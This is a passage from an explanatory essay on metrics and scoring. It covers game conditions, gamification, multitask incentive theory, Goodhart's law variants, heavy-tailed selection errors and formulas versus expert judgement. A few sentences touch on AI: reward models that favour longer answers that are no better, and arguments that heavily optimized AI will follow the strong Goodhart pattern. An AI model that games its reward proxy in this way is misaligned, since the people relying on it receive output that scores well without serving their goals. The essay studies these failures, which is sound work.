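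We can turn these ideas into five conditions. A score is fairly safe if players choose the game, can leave it, can change its rules, put the goal down afterwards, and lose little outside the game by doing badly. Choice lets a person look for a score that suits her. If it doesn't suit her after all, she can alter it or stop. Putting the goal down keeps it from crowding out whatever else she cares about, and low stakes mean she has no outside reason to keep chasing it. Here is how they apply to four kinds of score:

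| | Chose it? | Can leave? | Can change the rules? | Puts the goal down? | Little at stake outside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board game with friends | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language app | Yes | Yes, but loses the streak | No | Often not | Yes |
| Sales leaderboard | Usually not | Only by leaving the job | No | Perhaps after work | No |
| University ranking | No | No | No | No | No |

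A board game normally meets every condition. Nguyen describes friends opening a new one and learning that the winner is whoever collects the most green tokens. An hour later they are trying hard to get green tokens, and when the game ends they put them all in a bag. Players can also change the rules, as Nguyen does with *Sign*, a silent role-playing game in which each player invents signs to communicate a private truth. His house rule is that nobody ever reveals their truth, so the players never find out whether they succeeded. They all think this improves the game, which would make no sense if they cared about winning in any lasting way.

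Language apps mostly fail on two conditions, that users can change the rules and that they can set the goal aside. For a while, Martin rushed through the easiest Duolingo lessons just before midnight to keep up his streak, the number of consecutive days he had used the app. He admits he wasn't learning much. He had chosen the app, could have deleted it and had almost nothing to lose, so the other three conditions held. But unlike a board game, a streak has no end, and the longer it gets, the more the user loses by stopping.

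A sales leaderboard fails in nearly every other way. The salesperson may well forget about it on the train home, but she didn't ask for it, she can't rewrite it, and her bonus may depend on it. Nguyen says that nothing happens if you quit a game, but you get fired if you quit your KPIs (key performance indicators, the figures an employer judges you by).

University rankings break all five conditions from the university's point of view. A publisher can keep ranking a school that refuses to cooperate, and it will publish another table next year. Rothfeld repeats Nguyen's example of American law schools, which rose in the rankings by rejecting a larger share of applicants. They began encouraging unlikely candidates to apply so that they could reject more people. One professor told The New Yorker that it isn't unusual for rankings to influence hiring in philosophy, since the right recruit could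 let a department dominate a field such as Chinese philosophy.

A score that meets these conditions is safe, but it may not be any good. An optional sales leaderboard with no prizes would meet most of them and could still be tedious. To free people, a score also has to lead them into something worth doing.

### Professional sport, compulsive play and the factory floor

Several of the conditions don't hold for professional athletes. A tennis player on the tour can't change the rules by herself, and she loses her income if she stops. Nguyen counts her as an achievement player, and he doesn't think that is an inferior way to play. Suits would also say she is playing a game, because he requires only that she accept the rules so that there can be a match, even if she also hopes for the prize money.

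Suits thinks someone can put a game above everything else and still be playing it. In his example, a racing driver named Mario would be disqualified if he left the track. When a child crawls out in front of his car, Mario runs the child over and finishes the race. Suits argues that Mario is still playing, because he broke no rule of the race. If Suits is right, we can't assume an activity is harmless just because it's a game.

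Many professionals love their sport, though, so a person can flourish under a score that meets few of the conditions. A score can also meet the conditions and still do a person no good. Prospect's *C Thi Nguyen* points out that nobody was imposing game-like elements on Nguyen's climbing when the difficulty grades made him miserable. He had chosen the sport, could stop whenever he liked and had little to lose. The conditions therefore seem more like insurance, in that they limit what you lose if a score doesn't suit you but don't ensure that it will. Nguyen could drop the grades and look for elegant climbs instead, while a player who comes to hate tennis at 24 may have no other way to earn a living.

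Compulsive play poses a different problem for these conditions. Someone who is still feeding a slot machine at three in the morning chose to start, and nobody is stopping her from going home. Suits thinks games of pure chance appeal to bored people by supplying hope and fear without requiring any skill, which may help explain how she came to be playing. If "can leave" only means that she has permission, the slot machine meets the condition. It has to mean that she is able to stop and set the goal aside, and then the same machine can be harmless for one player and ruinous for another. So the conditions can't neatly separate safe games from dangerous institutions.

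The sociologist Michael Burawoy found an even harder case, because the workers made the game themselves. In the mid-1970s he spent ten months as a machine operator in an engine plant near Chicago, which he describes in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979). The plant paid by the piece above a guaranteed minimum. Operators turned their quotas into a game called "making out", in which they tried to produce enough to earn a decent bonus. They handed in no more than 140 per cent of the standard rate, because they expected managers to tighten the rate if anyone went over that, and they saved any surplus for a bad day. Burawoy was scornful at first but got drawn in.

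Making out helped the operators pass a dull shift and gave them some control over it. It also got them to work hard for the company. Burawoy argued that people who play a game come to consent to its rules, so the operators put their energy into beating the quotas instead of asking who set them. The game meets more of the conditions than a sales leaderboard does, because the operators had some say in its customs and could settle for the minimum pay if they tired of it. But the conditions cover only what the score does to the player, and Burawoy thought the important question was who else gains from the game.

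### Does making work more like a game help?

In 2011, the game designer Jane McGonigal made an optimistic case for *gamification*, which means bringing rankings, badges and leaderboards into our jobs, chores and schools. As Nguyen reports it, she argues that we should do this because the world doesn't fit us but games can. She has a point about the problem, since a lot of work is vague and badly matched to the people doing it, and Nguyen agrees that games offer relief from this.

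Ethan Mollick and Nancy Rothbard tested a version of her idea in *Mandatory Fun* (2014), a field experiment in which a company introduced a basketball-themed sales game for its salespeople. Those who consented to the game felt better at work, and those who didn't felt worse. This fits the condition about choice. But the researchers couldn't assign consent at random, and the people who consented may already have been more inclined to enjoy such a game. The result is also about mood, while a company that buys such a game presumably wants more sales.

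Education has better data. *The Gamification of Learning* (2020), a meta-analysis by Michael Sailer and Lisa Homner, pools the results of many experiments. On average, gamification raised what people learned by 0.49 standard deviations, which would put a typical learner ahead of about 69 per cent of the comparison group. The gains were smaller for motivation (0.36) and behaviour (0.25), and only the effect on learning held up well among the more rigorous studies. This is decent evidence that game elements can help people learn, but weaker evidence about their effects in a job, where the points may go on for years and affect someone's pay.

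Nguyen thinks McGonigal overlooks that game goals are peculiar because they're temporary. We can reshape them to make the struggle more fun because we drop them afterwards, and it doesn't matter what green tokens stand for. If we simplify our lasting goals in the same way, we may enjoy ourselves more but end up pursuing something else. He also worries that people will learn from games to expect clear, measurable values everywhere. His criticism seems right about Martin's streak but less convincing for a chore like washing up, where a family can race the clock and still see whether the plates are clean. Gamification seems safest where people can easily check that they're still getting what they wanted.

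Another option is to give people the kind of control over their existing scores that players have in games. Nguyen realized that he controlled a large metric himself, his students' grades, so in one class he now has the students design the grading system democratically. 99% Invisible reports that he thought their system was quite good but cared more about their arguments about what an education is for. The grades still have consequences outside the classroom.

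### Critics of *The Score*

David Runciman thinks Nguyen's split between liberating games and oppressive metrics is too binary. He writes in the London Review of Books that rules can be freeing or stifling because they are arbitrary. Boing Boing's *Games matter because games don't matter, says a philosopher* (2026) reports his review and gives an example of arbitrary rules from bridge, where a heart trick earns 30 points and a club trick 20.

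University rankings are arbitrary in a similar way. CGHE (2023), a research centre on higher education, argues that nobody has a rationale for their weights, such as 5 per cent for internationalisation and 10 per cent for graduate employability. Suppose one university scores 90 and 60 on these, another scores 60 and 80, and they tie on everything else. The second is ahead by half a point. If we swap the two weights, the first is ahead by two points. Runciman is right that the rules of bridge and of rankings are both arbitrary, but people rely on them for different things. Bridge players don't mind arbitrary rules, because they only want a good contest. A student reading the ranking wants to know which university is better, and the answer depends on a choice of weights she probably never sees.

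Runciman's other point is harder to answer. He argues that scores often break the private codes by which "self-serving professors, bishops and dukes" used to decide such matters among themselves, and that university rankings "are corrupting because they are useful". A score that constrains the people it ranks can free somebody else, such as an applicant with no family connections, who may be glad of even a crude ranking. Nguyen accepts that institutions need metrics to detect discrimination and prevent corruption, so he and Runciman may differ mainly in emphasis.

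In *Only One Company Makes the Game Monopoly*, Recht (2026) thinks the anthropologist David Graeber had already solved Nguyen's puzzle. In Graeber's view, games and bureaucracies both offer a fantasy of fairness in which everyone follows the same written rules. But a bureaucracy has the threat of force behind it, and powerful people who can rely on force don't need to understand the people below them, while those people have to think constantly about what the powerful might do. This explains well why a letter from the tax office is frightening and why some scoring systems are so hard to leave. It explains much less about a Duolingo streak or a ranking of philosophy departments, because neither involves a threat of force.

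Martin complains that Nguyen "frequently conflates games with metrics". He says that scoring is an integral part of a game, which would be a different activity without it, whereas people apply metrics to life after the fact. A country still has an economy if nobody publishes its GDP. He doubts that a list of GDPs amounts to a verdict at all, and suggests that people often just treat metrics *as if* they were scoring systems. This correction is useful because it means that people add the verdict to the number themselves and could sometimes refuse to. Martin advises noticing when a supposed score isn't really one and ignoring it. But he admits that this won't help his son, whose school grades will affect which colleges he can apply to regardless of what Martin thinks of them.

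They also disagree about BoardGameGeek, a website where players rate board games out of ten. Nguyen ends the book by praising it as the best use of rankings he has seen, because he thinks most serious users don't care much about the overall list. Martin, who has received many notes from the site's users, strongly disagrees and points out that publishers advertise their games' positions on the list.

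## The view that metrics fail as badly designed incentives

Many economists would say the teachers concentrate on the children scoring 45 because the district pays for one part of teaching, and so gets more of that part and less of the rest. This explanation doesn't involve values. On this view, a harmful metric is a badly designed incentive. It may still do more good than harm, and someone who understands how it fails may be able to design a better one.

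### Paying for one task out of two

Economists' standard account of incentive pay used to assume that each worker had a single task. An employer can't see how hard people work, so she pays them for output. Output depends partly on luck, so a bigger bonus makes people work harder but also makes their income less predictable, and the best bonus balances these two effects. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, thought this account couldn't explain why so many people receive a fixed wage, even in jobs where good measures of output exist.

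Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that most jobs involve several tasks, and employers can measure only some of them. A bonus therefore motivates people and also directs their attention to the measured tasks. One example is the American debate over paying teachers by test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers paid by scores to teach the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the opponents can be right even if teachers respond strongly to money and the test measures basic skills perfectly.

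Suppose a support engineer works ten hours a day, some of them answering customers' tickets and the rest repairing the faults that cause the tickets. Her firm counts the tickets she answers but not the faults she repairs. Suppose also that the value of her day is the square root of the product of her ticket hours and her repair hours, so the day is worth nothing if she spends no time on either task.

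| | Ticket hours (measured) | Repair hours (unmeasured) | Value of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bonus moves hours to tickets | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Bonus also draws out two more hours of repairs | 9 | 3 | 5.2 |
| Bonus draws out two more hours of tickets instead | 11 | 1 | 3.3 |

Moving from an even split to nine hours of tickets raises the metric by 80 per cent and cuts the value of her day from 5 to 3. But a bonus can also make people work more. If she stays two hours later and spends them on repairs, the day is worth 5.2, slightly more than before the bonus, so a distorting metric can still be worthwhile. The benefit is small here, because the firm has to fund the bonus, and twelve hours split evenly would have been worth 6. A manager who looks only at ticket hours can't tell the day worth 3 from the day worth 5.2, because both include nine hours of tickets.

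Holmstrom and Milgrom work out how large the bonus should be when the employer can't measure one of the tasks. In simplified form:

bonus rate = (value of an extra measured hour − value of the unmeasured work it displaces) ÷ (1 + a correction for risk)

The correction grows with the noise in the measure and with the worker's dislike of risk. If an extra hour of tickets is worth $10 and displaces half an hour of repairs worth $16 an hour, the top line is $2 and a small bonus is worthwhile. If it displaces a whole hour, the top line is negative and the firm would do better without a bonus. At the engineer's even split, an extra hour of either task adds the same value, so if a bonus just moves hours from one to the other, the best bonus is zero. But if answering tickets makes repairs easier by showing her where the faults are, a bonus for tickets can lead her to do more of both, and the formula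 gives a larger bonus.

A fixed wage can be the best contract even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a contractor remodelling a home. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his courtesy, advice or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if he neglects these entirely. If both kinds of work are equally tiring per hour, any bonus for punctuality makes him put all his effort into punctuality. Without a bonus, he is willing to divide his time as the owner asks. This result assumes, as most earlier models did not, that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay, since otherwise a contractor on a fixed wage would do nothing.

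*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by their distortion and risk. Roughly, a measure is risky if it varies for reasons the worker can't control, and distorted if the actions that raise it most aren't the ones that add the most value. Employers often have to accept more of one to reduce the other. For example, a firm's annual profit reflects everything an engineer does but depends mostly on other people, while her ticket count is mostly under her control but leaves out half her job.

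One way to picture distortion is as the angle between two arrows, one pointing towards the mix of work that raises the metric fastest and the other towards the mix that raises value fastest. There is no distortion when the arrows point the same way, and when they are at right angles, a small increase in the metric adds no value. At the engineer's even split, the metric arrow points towards tickets alone and the value arrow towards equal amounts of both tasks, so the angle is 45 degrees. After she moves to nine hours of tickets and one of repairs, another hour of repairs is worth nine times as much as another hour of tickets, and the angle grows to about 84 degrees. A measure that looked tolerable before anyone responded to it can therefore become a very poor guide afterwards.

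### Four ways a proxy can fail

The multitask model is about people who respond to a reward. Manheim and Garrabrant also include failures in which nobody is seeking a reward. They divide Goodhart's law into four variants, according to what breaks the link between the proxy and the goal.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone with different goals breaks the link between the measure and what it was meant to track. The usual example is a story, possibly untrue, that the British in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and the scheme left more cobras than before.

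In *causal* Goodhart, the person using the proxy breaks its link to the goal by acting on it. Wind speed is a good guide to where a windmill will produce power, but building enough windmills in one valley changes the wind. People can also change something that was only a sign of the goal, as when a teacher alters test marks without teaching the students anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from AI models that score answers. If longer answers tend to be better only because they are more informative, selecting for length can produce longer answers that are no better.

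*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a proxy takes values far outside the range in which people checked it. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for. Someone who uses it to predict storm damage could do well for years and then badly underestimate the damage from a hurricane. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of intelligent agents, points out that this kind of failure is hard to anticipate because it involves a sharp change in behaviour.

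*Regressional* Goodhart requires only that the proxy is imperfect. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will end up with some tall people who can't play. This can happen even if no one cheats or misunderstands anything, and even if the relationship between height and ability is the same at every height.

Distinguishing the variants is useful because they need different remedies. A different reward might have stopped people breeding cobras, but it wouldn't make the wind instrument more accurate. But real cases often involve several variants at once. A school that pays teachers for high marks may get altered answer sheets, and will also reward some teachers whose pupils were lucky on the day.

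### Choosing the best of a hundred

Regressional Goodhart is simple enough to calculate. Suppose a firm tests 100 candidates for a job and hires the one with the highest score. Each score is the candidate's true value plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 (a standard normal distribution). About one in six candidates therefore has a true value above 1.

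The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.51 on average. Scores are more spread out because they combine value and error. Their variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is √2, and the winning score is about 2.51 × √2 = 3.55 on average. Since value and error vary equally, each accounts for half of a high score on average, so the winner's value is only about 1.77. If the firm could see value directly, it would hire someone worth about 2.51 on average.

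If the firm takes the score at face value, it expects twice what it gets. But it is still much better off than if it had hired at random, which would give an average value of 0. Testing more people also keeps helping, and with 1,000 candidates the winner's value rises to about 2.29.

*Embedded Agency* describes this variant as the easiest to beat ("just use Bayes!"), while Manheim and Garrabrant say it can't be avoided. Both are right, in that the firm can correct its expectations but will still sometimes miss the best candidate because it can't see the errors. By Bayes' theorem, it should halve each score to estimate the candidate's value, which removes the false expectation but doesn't change who comes first. The correction can change the choice if some tests are more accurate than others. Say one candidate scores 3 on this test and another scores 2.5 on a test whose errors are half as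 large. The firm should expect values of 1.5 and 2.0 respectively, so it should hire the second candidate despite the lower score.

### When a few errors are enormous

So far the errors have followed a bell curve, so very large errors almost never happen. A candidate who scores 6 could have a value of 3 and an error of 3, or a value of 0 and an error of 6. The first combination is about 8,000 times more likely, because an error of 6 is so rare.

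Now suppose the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that they become rarer much more slowly as they get bigger. If doubling an error makes it only about 11 times rarer, the comparison reverses, and the score of 6 is about eight times more likely to come from an average candidate with a huge error than from a very good candidate with a moderate one.

This can remove the gain from selection altogether. Suppose the firm's scores are exact, except that a scanner misreads one answer sheet in a hundred and adds a random amount between 0 and 1,000. With ten candidates, the scanner usually misreads none, and the firm hires someone worth about 1.4 on average. With 10,000 candidates, it misreads about a hundred sheets, and the firm almost always hires whoever got the largest error. That person is worth barely more than someone picked at random, so the firm chooses worse than it did with ten candidates.

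El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove more general results of this kind. They distinguish a *weak* Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a *strong* one, in which it is harmful. With normal errors, the correlation between measure and goal among the top candidates falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. In one heavy-tailed case, where the goal has a maximum but the error does not, stricter selection at first improves the expected result, then worsens it until it is back to what it would be with no selection. If the goal has the heavier tail, the measure becomes an excellent guide at the very top.

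They also suggest a rule of thumb, but it is too pessimistic as general advice. By this rule, even with a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, selecting more strictly than roughly the top half may be counterproductive, and choosing the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. In the first hiring example the correlation is only about 0.71, yet stricter selection never stops helping. In another heavy-tailed case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, harm begins at about the top one in four million, whereas the rule puts it at about one in 256.

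Most of these results assume that the error is unrelated to the goal. If instead the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors, strict enough selection will favour those options, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the expected loss can grow without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a version of the theory that does not assume independence.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also ran a small simulation of a recommendation system. They compared 100,000 possible algorithms on a measure that underestimated how easily the user would become addicted to what he was shown. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, but the algorithm that did best on the measure scored only 986 on the goal, while the best one available would have scored 56,539. As they acknowledge, this isn't compelling evidence about real systems, because they chose the user's behaviour themselves. It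 does show that a measure can correlate strongly with a goal overall and still give the top score to an option that serves the goal badly.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that the strong form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under heavy optimization. They want to limit how far developers optimize such systems because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. That uncertainty may justify caution, but not knowing how large a metric's errors can get isn't evidence that the errors are heavy-tailed. Finding out requires examining the highest-scoring cases to see what is wrong with them.

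### Is proxy failure a single mechanism?

In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, afraid of bubonic plague, offered a reward for every dead rat. When the heaps of corpses became a nuisance, they paid for tails instead. Soon people saw live rats without tails in the city, and some residents had started breeding rats. When the scheme ended, the breeders released their now worthless animals. John and colleagues argue that the same failure occurs in brains and in evolution, where nobody is cheating.

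In their terms, a *regulator* has a goal and uses a proxy to reward or select *agents*. In Hanoi, the regulator was the colonial government and the agents were the people bringing in tails. A regulator can't foresee everything the agents might do, so even a carefully chosen proxy may fail later. It also has to choose between options, which it can only do consistently by ranking them on a single scale.

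John and colleagues think that a pressure towards failure arises under two conditions. Rewards or selection must depend on the proxy, and the system must be complex enough that some ways of raising the proxy don't serve the goal. These ways are often easier, so agents tend to find them. Agents don't have to look for them, because random variation followed by selection eventually has the same result.

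Addiction is their main example of failure without intention. The brain uses dopamine signals as a rough proxy for the value of different actions when it allocates its limited time and attention. The agents are the brain's representations of those actions, which compete for these resources. Many addictive drugs interfere with the signal directly, so the brain comes to overvalue taking them, whatever their effect on the person's health. The structure is similar to Hanoi's, except that these agents have no intention to deceive.

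The pressure doesn't always lead to failure. Some proxies stay accurate because agents can't fake them. A regulator may also be under pressure. A firm that rewards its staff for the wrong things may lose business to its competitors. An institution that faces little pressure of this kind can keep a bad proxy for years.

About twenty commentaries appeared with the article. A critical one argues that two of the biological examples aren't failures. One is the race among newborn marsupials to reach a teat. The other is runaway sexual selection, in which females' preference for showy males and the males' showiness drive each other to extremes. If most females prefer long tails, a female who chooses a long-tailed male is likely to have sons who attract mates, so the tail is still a good guide to how many descendants she will have. Whether the proxy has failed depends on which goal we attribute to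 her. The commentary suggests warning coloration as a better example and puts more emphasis on the costs of such signals.

This problem also affects institutions whose goals are in dispute. A parent who wants her son to get into university and a teacher who wants him to enjoy mathematics may disagree about whether a test has failed.

The theory is also hard to refute. Nearly every real institution meets both conditions, and if its proxy holds up, John and colleagues can say something counterbalanced the pressure. They do make a riskier claim, that more complex systems are more prone to proxy failure, but acknowledge that it still needs rigorous testing.

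Braganza, John and colleagues (2024) reply in *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity* that the commentaries confirmed their main proposition and could be the beginning of a new field, "proxynomics". The range of examples suggests a common pattern, but researchers in many fields can describe their problems in the same terms even if the causes differ in ways that matter. For example, whatever would have stopped the rat farms won't help an addict. The theory is more useful when we use it to find what keeps a particular proxy accurate, which we may then be able to strengthen.

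### Designing better incentives

Manheim says people often ignore even the best-known step in building a better metric, which is to choose one that corresponds to the goal. On this view, people who can't find such a metric have several other remedies.

The simplest remedy is to weaken the reward, and some business practices fit Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for doing so. When they wrote, firms such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of their sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay for profit or sales. A franchisee has a reason to look after her restaurant because she also benefits from its long-term value, but a salaried manager with a large sales bonus might run it down. Similarly, electronics firms were more likely to use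 their own employees than independent representatives where each person's sales were hard to measure. These comparisons of existing arrangements suggest that businesses often weaken incentives where the theory recommends it. However, the firms may have had other reasons for their choices, and the comparisons don't show how much they gained.

Employers can also split up the job. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, it is better to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. The support firm could pay one engineer by the ticket and another a fixed wage to repair faults. Splitting the job is much harder in a classroom, where a teacher may explain fractions and encourage curiosity in the same five minutes.

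Adding measures helps if they cover what the old one left out. If the firm could count repairs as accurately as tickets, it could reward both. But several measures with published weights can still be easy to game, because people who know the weights can work out which measure is easiest to raise. *U.S. News* ranks American law schools on their reputation, selectivity, graduate employment and resources. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) reports that schools have cut the number of full-time students to raise their median admission-test scores, and have created make-work jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

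Random audits make cheating riskier. Suppose a false record earns a clerk $100 and inspectors check one record in ten. If she loses the $100 when they catch her, cheating stops paying on average once the fine exceeds $900. This calculation is hypothetical and assumes that inspectors can recognize a false record. Inspectors who visited a few of Hanoi's rat catchers might have discovered the farms. But audits do little about shifts in effort. A teacher who drills her class for the test hasn't falsified anything, so an inspector would have to watch her teach to notice the problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom offer some indirect support for such checks, observing that manufacturers who pay by the piece often monitor quality carefully too.

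Institutions can also keep their criteria secret. The idea goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study every part of a subject if they couldn't know which part the test would cover. Ederer and colleagues analysed when this works, using a model in which a worker has two tasks and only she knows which one she finds easier.

Suppose a worker earns $100 an hour for one of two tasks, and her employer tosses a coin after she has finished to decide which. If she spends ten hours on one task, she gets either $1,000 or nothing. If she spends five hours on each, she gets $500 for certain. Both choices average $500, so if she dislikes risk she will split her time evenly. But if one task is so easy for her that she could do twelve hours of it for the same effort, working only on that task would pay $600 on average, and she might take the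 gamble unless she was fairly cautious.

In the model, secrecy beats every open scheme of a similar kind if the worker only slightly prefers one task to the other, or if she strongly dislikes risk and the measurements are accurate. An open scheme is better if she doesn't much mind risk, or if the employer has little need for balanced work, because under secrecy the employer has to pay people more to accept the uncertainty. These results are theoretical, and real examples mainly show that secrecy appeals to people who run scoring systems. In 2010 *U.S. News* signalled that it would stop being "totally transparent about key methodology details", but that doesn't show whether law schools gamed the ranking any less.

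### What institutions lose with each remedy

Nguyen's argument about scale suggests an objection to this approach, which is that institutions use metrics because they need simple numbers that strangers can compare and check. Each remedy makes metrics less useful for this purpose. If criteria are secret, outsiders can't check the result, and a hospital that loses money because of them can't easily appeal. A thorough audit needs someone who can judge the work itself, which is expensive and brings back the personal judgement the metric was supposed to replace. Weaker rewards leave a head office with less influence over branches it can't observe.

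Several measures also tend to turn back into one. A ministry may publish ten figures for each hospital, but to decide which hospital gets the money, it needs a ranking. John and colleagues' point about consistent choice applies here, because the ministry can consider a great deal of information but has to end up with a single scale. If it uses a published formula, hospitals can game it. Leaving the decision to officials makes the process harder to game, but gives hospitals less protection from an official's prejudices.

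An essay on Goodhart's law, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, calls the history of attempts to get metrics right "pretty disappointing". It raises the question of whether some measures could at least last for a useful time, or break down in ways that are easy to diagnose. This is a more realistic aim than a metric nobody can game. The support firm, for example, could keep its ticket bonus but also count how many customers come back with the same fault, and drop the bonus if both numbers start rising together.

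## The view that numbers correct unreliable judgement

Nguyen and the economists both compare a metric with the goal it is supposed to serve, and almost any metric looks poor by that standard. Psychologists who study prediction compare it with what an institution would otherwise use, which is usually someone's judgement. A parole board that drops its scoring table for being crude still has to decide whom to release, and the psychiatrist it consults may be wrong more often than the table.

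### Formulas against experts

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess made this comparison for the Illinois parole board in the 1920s. Burgess listed 21 facts about each prisoner, such as his age, his offence and whether he had ever held a job. He scored each fact 1 or 0 and added up the scores. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points in their favour committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

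Burgess also had two prison psychiatrists' predictions for 1,000 men. When the psychiatrists expected a man to keep to his parole, one was right 85 per cent of the time and the other 80. When they expected him to break it, they were right 30 and 51 per cent of the time respectively. Burgess's sum, with ten points as the dividing line, was right 86 per cent of the time for the first kind of prediction and 51 per cent for the second. It roughly matched the better psychiatrist on each, and it gave an answer for every man, while the psychiatrists could say they were uncertain.

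Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, collected studies like this in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He called a prediction clinical if a specialist made it informally, in her head, and mechanical if it followed a rule that a clerk or a computer could apply. Both methods had to use the same information and choose between a few possible outcomes. About 20 such comparisons existed by then, according to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. Meehl reported that the mechanical method did about as well or better in all but one.

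In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* and found that mechanical methods were about 10 per cent more accurate than clinicians on average. In their main count, mechanical methods were substantially more accurate in 46 per cent of the comparisons, clinicians were in 6 per cent, and the two were close in the rest. Other ways of analysing the data put the share won by mechanical methods between 33 and 47 per cent. Recht also cites a 2006 review of 48 predictions, in which statistical methods won 52 per cent and clinicians 10 per cent.

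Clinicians and formulas predicted about equally well in nearly half of the 136 studies, so clinicians' judgement has some value. But when the results are close, the formula is still the better choice if it costs less than an hour of a psychiatrist's time.

### Why crude formulas do well

Even a crude formula can predict better than expert judgement. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes described 111 graduate students whom the University of Oregon had admitted to study psychology. Their professors later rated them on a five-point scale. Dawes tried to predict these ratings from each student's score on the GRE (a standardized admissions test), undergraduate grades, and the selectivity of their college. The sum of the three, weighted equally, had a correlation of 0.48 with the professors' ratings, compared with 0.19 for the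 admissions committee's own ratings.

The gap is less certain than the two figures suggest. Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students for the committee's figure, because the committee kept changing its rating scale slightly. Every student in the sample had also got in, so the committee had already removed the people it rated lowest, and this probably weakened its correlation more than the formula's. But other studies gave similar results. These are the correlations between prediction and outcome in four of the studies that Dawes tabulates:

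| Prediction | Human judges | Formula imitating each judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

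The last column shows the usual statistical method, which is to choose the weights that best fit past cases and then try them on new ones. With few past cases, the weights partly fit chance patterns in the data. Dawes says there should be at least 15 or 20 cases for every fact in the formula before fitted weights do better than equal ones. Equal weights did better in the studies of students' grades, which had 90 students and ten facts, while fitted weights did better in the psychiatric study, which had 861 patients and 11 test scores.

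Even random weights did better than the judges, as long as each fact counted in the right direction, because changing the weights usually changes the results very little. Suppose one formula counts grades twice and the test once, and another does the reverse. If grades and test scores are unrelated, the results of the two formulas still correlate at 0.80, and those of a formula with equal weights correlate at about 0.95 with either.

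People find it hard to combine scores measured on different scales. Dawes asks us to compare an applicant who has a GRE score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 with one who has 680 and 3.7. Most people wouldn't know whether 70 more points on the test make up for a grade average 0.4 lower. A formula first converts each score into the number of standard deviations from the average, then adds the results. Suppose applicants average 650 on the test and 3.5 in grades, with standard deviations of 50 and 0.2. The first applicant is 2 standard deviations above average on the test and 1 below on grades, for a total of 1. The second is 0.6 above on the test and 1 above on grades, for a total of 1.6, and so ranks higher.

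Experts are still essential, because somebody has to know which facts matter and recognize them. In one study Dawes cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and rated how severe each case was overall. The doctors noticed the right features but combined them badly, and their overall ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived. A formula that used the features they had recorded did predict survival.

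### Judges who disagree with themselves

In every row of the table, a formula that imitated a judge predicted better than the judge did. One explanation is that people apply their own policy unevenly. An admissions tutor may give grades less weight on Friday afternoon, or after reading a dull file, than she usually does, whereas a formula based on her usual policy gives them the same weight every time. Formulas with random weights did about as well as these imitations, which suggests that the improvement came from consistency rather than from the judge's particular policy.

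Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein wrote a book about such inconsistency, *Noise* (2021). They distinguish *bias*, an error in the same direction each time, from *noise*, unwanted variation between judgements that ought to agree. At one insurance company, they asked underwriters to price the same cases independently. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 per cent, but the typical difference was 55 per cent. They also describe a study in which 208 American federal judges proposed sentences for the same hypothetical cases. In one case, the average prison term was about a year and the longest was 15 years.

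Noise makes judgements less accurate even if they are right on average. Suppose 30 of every 100 prisoners with a certain record reoffend. We can score a forecast by squaring the difference between it and the outcome, counting reoffending as 1 and not reoffending as 0, so lower scores are better. A table that gives every such prisoner a 0.3 chance of reoffending scores 0.21 on average. A psychiatrist who says 0.1 half the time and 0.5 the other half, for reasons unconnected with the prisoner, also averages 0.3 but scores 0.25.

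Recht generalizes this argument. Once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average score, the best forecast for a person depends only on how often people with the same recorded facts had the outcome being predicted. He calls the contest "a rigged game" and says statistical rules win it almost by definition. That goes a little too far, because a psychiatrist who noticed something relevant that wasn't in the record could still beat the table. The studies were needed to show that specialists seldom notice enough to make up for their inconsistency.

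Consistency is also a risk, because a wrong formula is wrong in the same way about everybody. Recht points out that some medical risk scores stay unchanged for decades, although they can lose accuracy within a few years.

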